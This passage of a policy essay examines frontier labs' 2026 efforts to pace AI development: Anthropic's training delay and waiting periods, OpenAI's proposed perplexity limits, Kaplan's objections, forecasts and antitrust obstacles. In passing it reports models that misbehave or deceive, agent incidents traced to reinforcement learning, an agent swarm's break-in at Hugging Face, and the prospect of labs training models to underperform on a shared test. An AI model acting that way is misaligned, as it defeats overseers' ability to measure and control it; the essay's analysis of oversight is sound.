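Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for its rivals. Embedded evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An outside tester who receives a model shortly before release can find out what it does, but not whether the lab shortened an internal test or used the model for research earlier than promised. Someone inside the company might be able to find out both.

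Evaluators may be less independent when a lab grants them access voluntarily, because they may be reluctant to criticize the lab in public if it can withdraw that access. A law requiring access would remove that problem, and by November Amodei was asking for one.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023, when the idea first became popular. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei believes one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

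By that night, rivals Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly endorsed the plan, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so it has a commercial interest in fast AI development. Altman later told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

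The US government then gave the first step some support, but labs can ignore a practice that a government only advocates. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar measures across the industry, and that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

### Anthropic's measures of November 30

In a second essay, Amodei announced three measures Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had. It wanted time to improve both, especially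 the protection of its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

The third measure is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei thinks labs should not let this process run without human involvement. He wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency lengthen it. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a dangerous model even if the lab used it only internally.

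The 14-day wait drew the most criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the wait was so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. He now thought 85 was a fairer figure, and that the only safe choice was to stop.

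### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of each measure. Its model predicts that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When training starts in January, Anthropic can use what its researchers have learned since November, so the resulting model should be better than one trained on schedule.

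The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table combines their estimates with Lifland's medians.

| Length of wait | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
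|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 for the first two estimates) | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that waiting for a new model slows research only a little, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

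Both estimates come from one model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they are not fully independent. Lifland warns that they are highly uncertain, that the estimate for the training delay is probably slightly too low, and that the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its forecasters might therefore be inclined to find short delays inadequate, though Lifland praised the waiting period and called even 14 days "non-negligible".

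Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the estimate, but Amodei's essay contains a partial answer. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That argument is about how much ground Anthropic loses to rivals, and it can be right even if the delay barely affects when dangerous AI arrives. The delay was also meant mainly to improve security and alignment, so its value depends on what Anthropic fixes by January. If the model weights are much harder to steal by then, the delay will have done some good even if it did not postpone dangerous AI.

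Lifland disagrees with Amodei more deeply about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would also require an agreement with China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate.

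### OpenAI's proposed limits

Later on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As Constantin (2026) describes the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

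OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct fragment)

perplexity = e^loss

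If a model always gives the correct fragment a probability of 25%, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that labs agree not to go below.

Jakub Pachocki had suggested the measure eight days earlier, when he published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. He admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more computing power, so a lab could not get around the limit just by using its chips more efficiently.

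The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. As Constantin points out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. But without a defined limit, nobody can tell when OpenAI would have to stop.

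### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but argues that loss would make a poor limit by itself.

He first objects that a limit on loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs measure loss before reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on an index of overall capability and GPT-4o scores 127. A limit on loss would treat them as equally capable.

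Labs could also game the measure. Each calculates its loss on its own private code, which may be easier or harder to predict than a rival's, so outsiders cannot compare the scores. A common test set would allow comparison, but a lab that knew the set's contents could train its models to do badly on it while keeping them just as capable at everything else.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that limiting pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The summer's incidents support this objection, because both companies had traced their agents' behavior partly to reinforcement learning.

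Even a cap on perplexity that every lab obeyed would leave a lot of room for progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35–75%. If the result also applies to the leading labs, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap led labs to put all their effort into other methods.

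Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, which is useful to its competitor OpenAI, and said he was "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Few other cases have such direct evidence that one lab's openness led a rival to be more open. Sharing the curve also gives less reason to suspect Kaplan of defending the kind of training that suits his company.

### Accidents, faster progress and politics

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which did little economic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every lab to act as if the break-in had happened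 to it.

Outside evidence supports both reasons. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The accidents also explain the timing of the first pauses better than rivalry does, since each lab stopped training after its own models misbehaved. They do not explain the November delay, which Anthropic says did not follow an incident.

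Employees had also asked for a slower pace in their July statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the statement. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the accidents that prompted it.

Politics may have influenced the November announcements. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A lab that expects regulation has a reason to publish its preferred version first, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published theirs on the same day. OpenAI's proposal came a few hours after Amodei's but was probably not written in response, since Pachocki had already published the central idea.

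### Competition to appear safest

Nolan wrote in September that the two companies appeared to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. The table sorts their main moves by how much each requires the company to give up and how much it depends on rivals.

| Move | Cost to the lab | Can outsiders check it? | Does it bind without rivals? | Did a rival match it? |
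|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for an option to pause (June) | Almost none | Nothing to check | No | Both labs endorsed the employees' similar request |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause (August) | Some lost training time | Mostly its own account | Yes | Yes, Anthropic disclosed one within weeks |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (September) | Exposure of internal problems | Yes, through the evaluators | Yes | Rivals endorsed the plan; OpenAI brought in outsiders to review one incident |
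| OpenAI's delay for its top models (September) | "Real competitive cost", according to OpenAI | Mostly its own account | Yes | Anthropic delayed training in November, without an incident |
| OpenAI's publication of its loss (November) | Helps rivals judge its progress | Hardly, because the test data are private | Yes | Yes, Anthropic published its own 12 days later |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay (November) | Possibly billions in later sales | Only from inside | Yes | Not since |
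| Anthropic's pause on general releases (November) | Sales of the withheld models | Yes, anyone can | Yes | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (November) | Small | Only from inside | Yes, as an experiment | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's agreed limits (November) | None until labs set one | No checker named | No | Anthropic shared data but disputed the measure |

Rivals were quickest to match the moves that required less sacrifice. They endorsed Amodei's plan within a day, and Anthropic published its loss curve within two weeks of OpenAI's. No rival has announced that it will copy the release pause or the waiting period, though they have had only a few days to decide. The training pauses are an exception, since both labs made them despite the large sacrifice, but most followed accidents that would have given a lab a reason to stop even without competitors.

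The cost of the six-week delay is uncertain. If a three-month delay would cost Anthropic about $5.4 billion in sales, six weeks would cost roughly $2.5 billion, assuming the delay also postpones the release and growth depends on the new model. The release pause is a more convincing signal because it is easier to verify and gives up revenue more directly. It may have cost little at first, though, since Anthropic had released a new model on November 9.

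Anthropic's share price initially rose about 8% after the announcement, to $98.85, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. There is no comparable evidence about users. A lab may gain from appearing careful, but the incentive is strongest for visible actions that require little sacrifice.

### The suspicion of marketing

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Labs do work in such cycles, and outsiders cannot see what Anthropic had scheduled for November. Other commenters replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be risking its reputation for a very small gain. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle whether the pause was real if they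 had access to the original training schedule and permission to publish their findings.

Some also suspect that leading labs want rules that protect them from newcomers. Outside testing and resident evaluators would be a relatively small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but could be a serious burden for a start-up. A shared limit on the pace of development would also tend to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Amodei wants stricter controls on China's access to advanced chips, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

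Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that serves its own interests. The rest of his proposal is the best evidence against the charge of self-interest. A company trying to protect itself would normally want one lenient federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. The proposed rules would also apply to frontier labs, so they would not cover most start-ups until those companies built models as powerful as Anthropic's.

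That does not show that the proposals are free of self-interest, since a law can benefit both the public and the companies that asked for it. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests. His complaint is instead that it is racing to superintelligence to lead a race to the top on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. If even the best safeguards are still inadequate, the faster race may do more harm than the better safeguards prevent.

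### Why antitrust law complicates an agreement

Careful labs would not fall behind if all labs slowed down together. But Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is a large part of the problem. The Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially harsh on agreements simply to limit output, and they could see a pact to delay new models as one. Customers who believed the pact had raised prices could sue for three times their losses.

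Good intentions would not necessarily protect the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had agreed not to compete on price argued that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Labs could make a similar argument about a race to build superintelligence, with stronger evidence of danger, but they would be taking a considerable risk.

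The law leaves labs several safer options, and most of what they did in 2026 fits them. A company may decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. Competitors may usually develop technical standards together, so agreeing on how to measure a model is less risky than agreeing on when to release it. They may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually. That is safer than signing a pact, but a court might still infer an agreement if each lab made its promise on the understanding that the others would do the same.

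The legal risk gives labs a legitimate reason to ask for government action instead of making a deal, but they can also use it as an excuse to do neither. It does not prevent any of them from copying Anthropic's waiting period immediately.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

The other American labs have mostly made only statements. Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's September plan, but neither Google nor xAI appears to have announced a training delay like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google DeepMind and Meta employees signed the July statement, but Parekh names no one from Meta among the leaders who endorsed the plan. A lab that is behind has little to lose by endorsing a slowdown, because it can continue development until a rule binds everyone and may catch up if the leading labs stop first.

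Governments were slower to respond. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White reported mixed reactions from policymakers worldwide, and Parekh wrote that both Washington and Beijing had declined to take up the September call. The US has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. No Chinese lab appears to have announced a voluntary pause.

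Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would erase about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size if American research stopped completely and Chinese labs kept going. Anthropic is continuing its research, so the delay should reduce the lead by much less, and it does little to postpone dangerous AI for the same reason.
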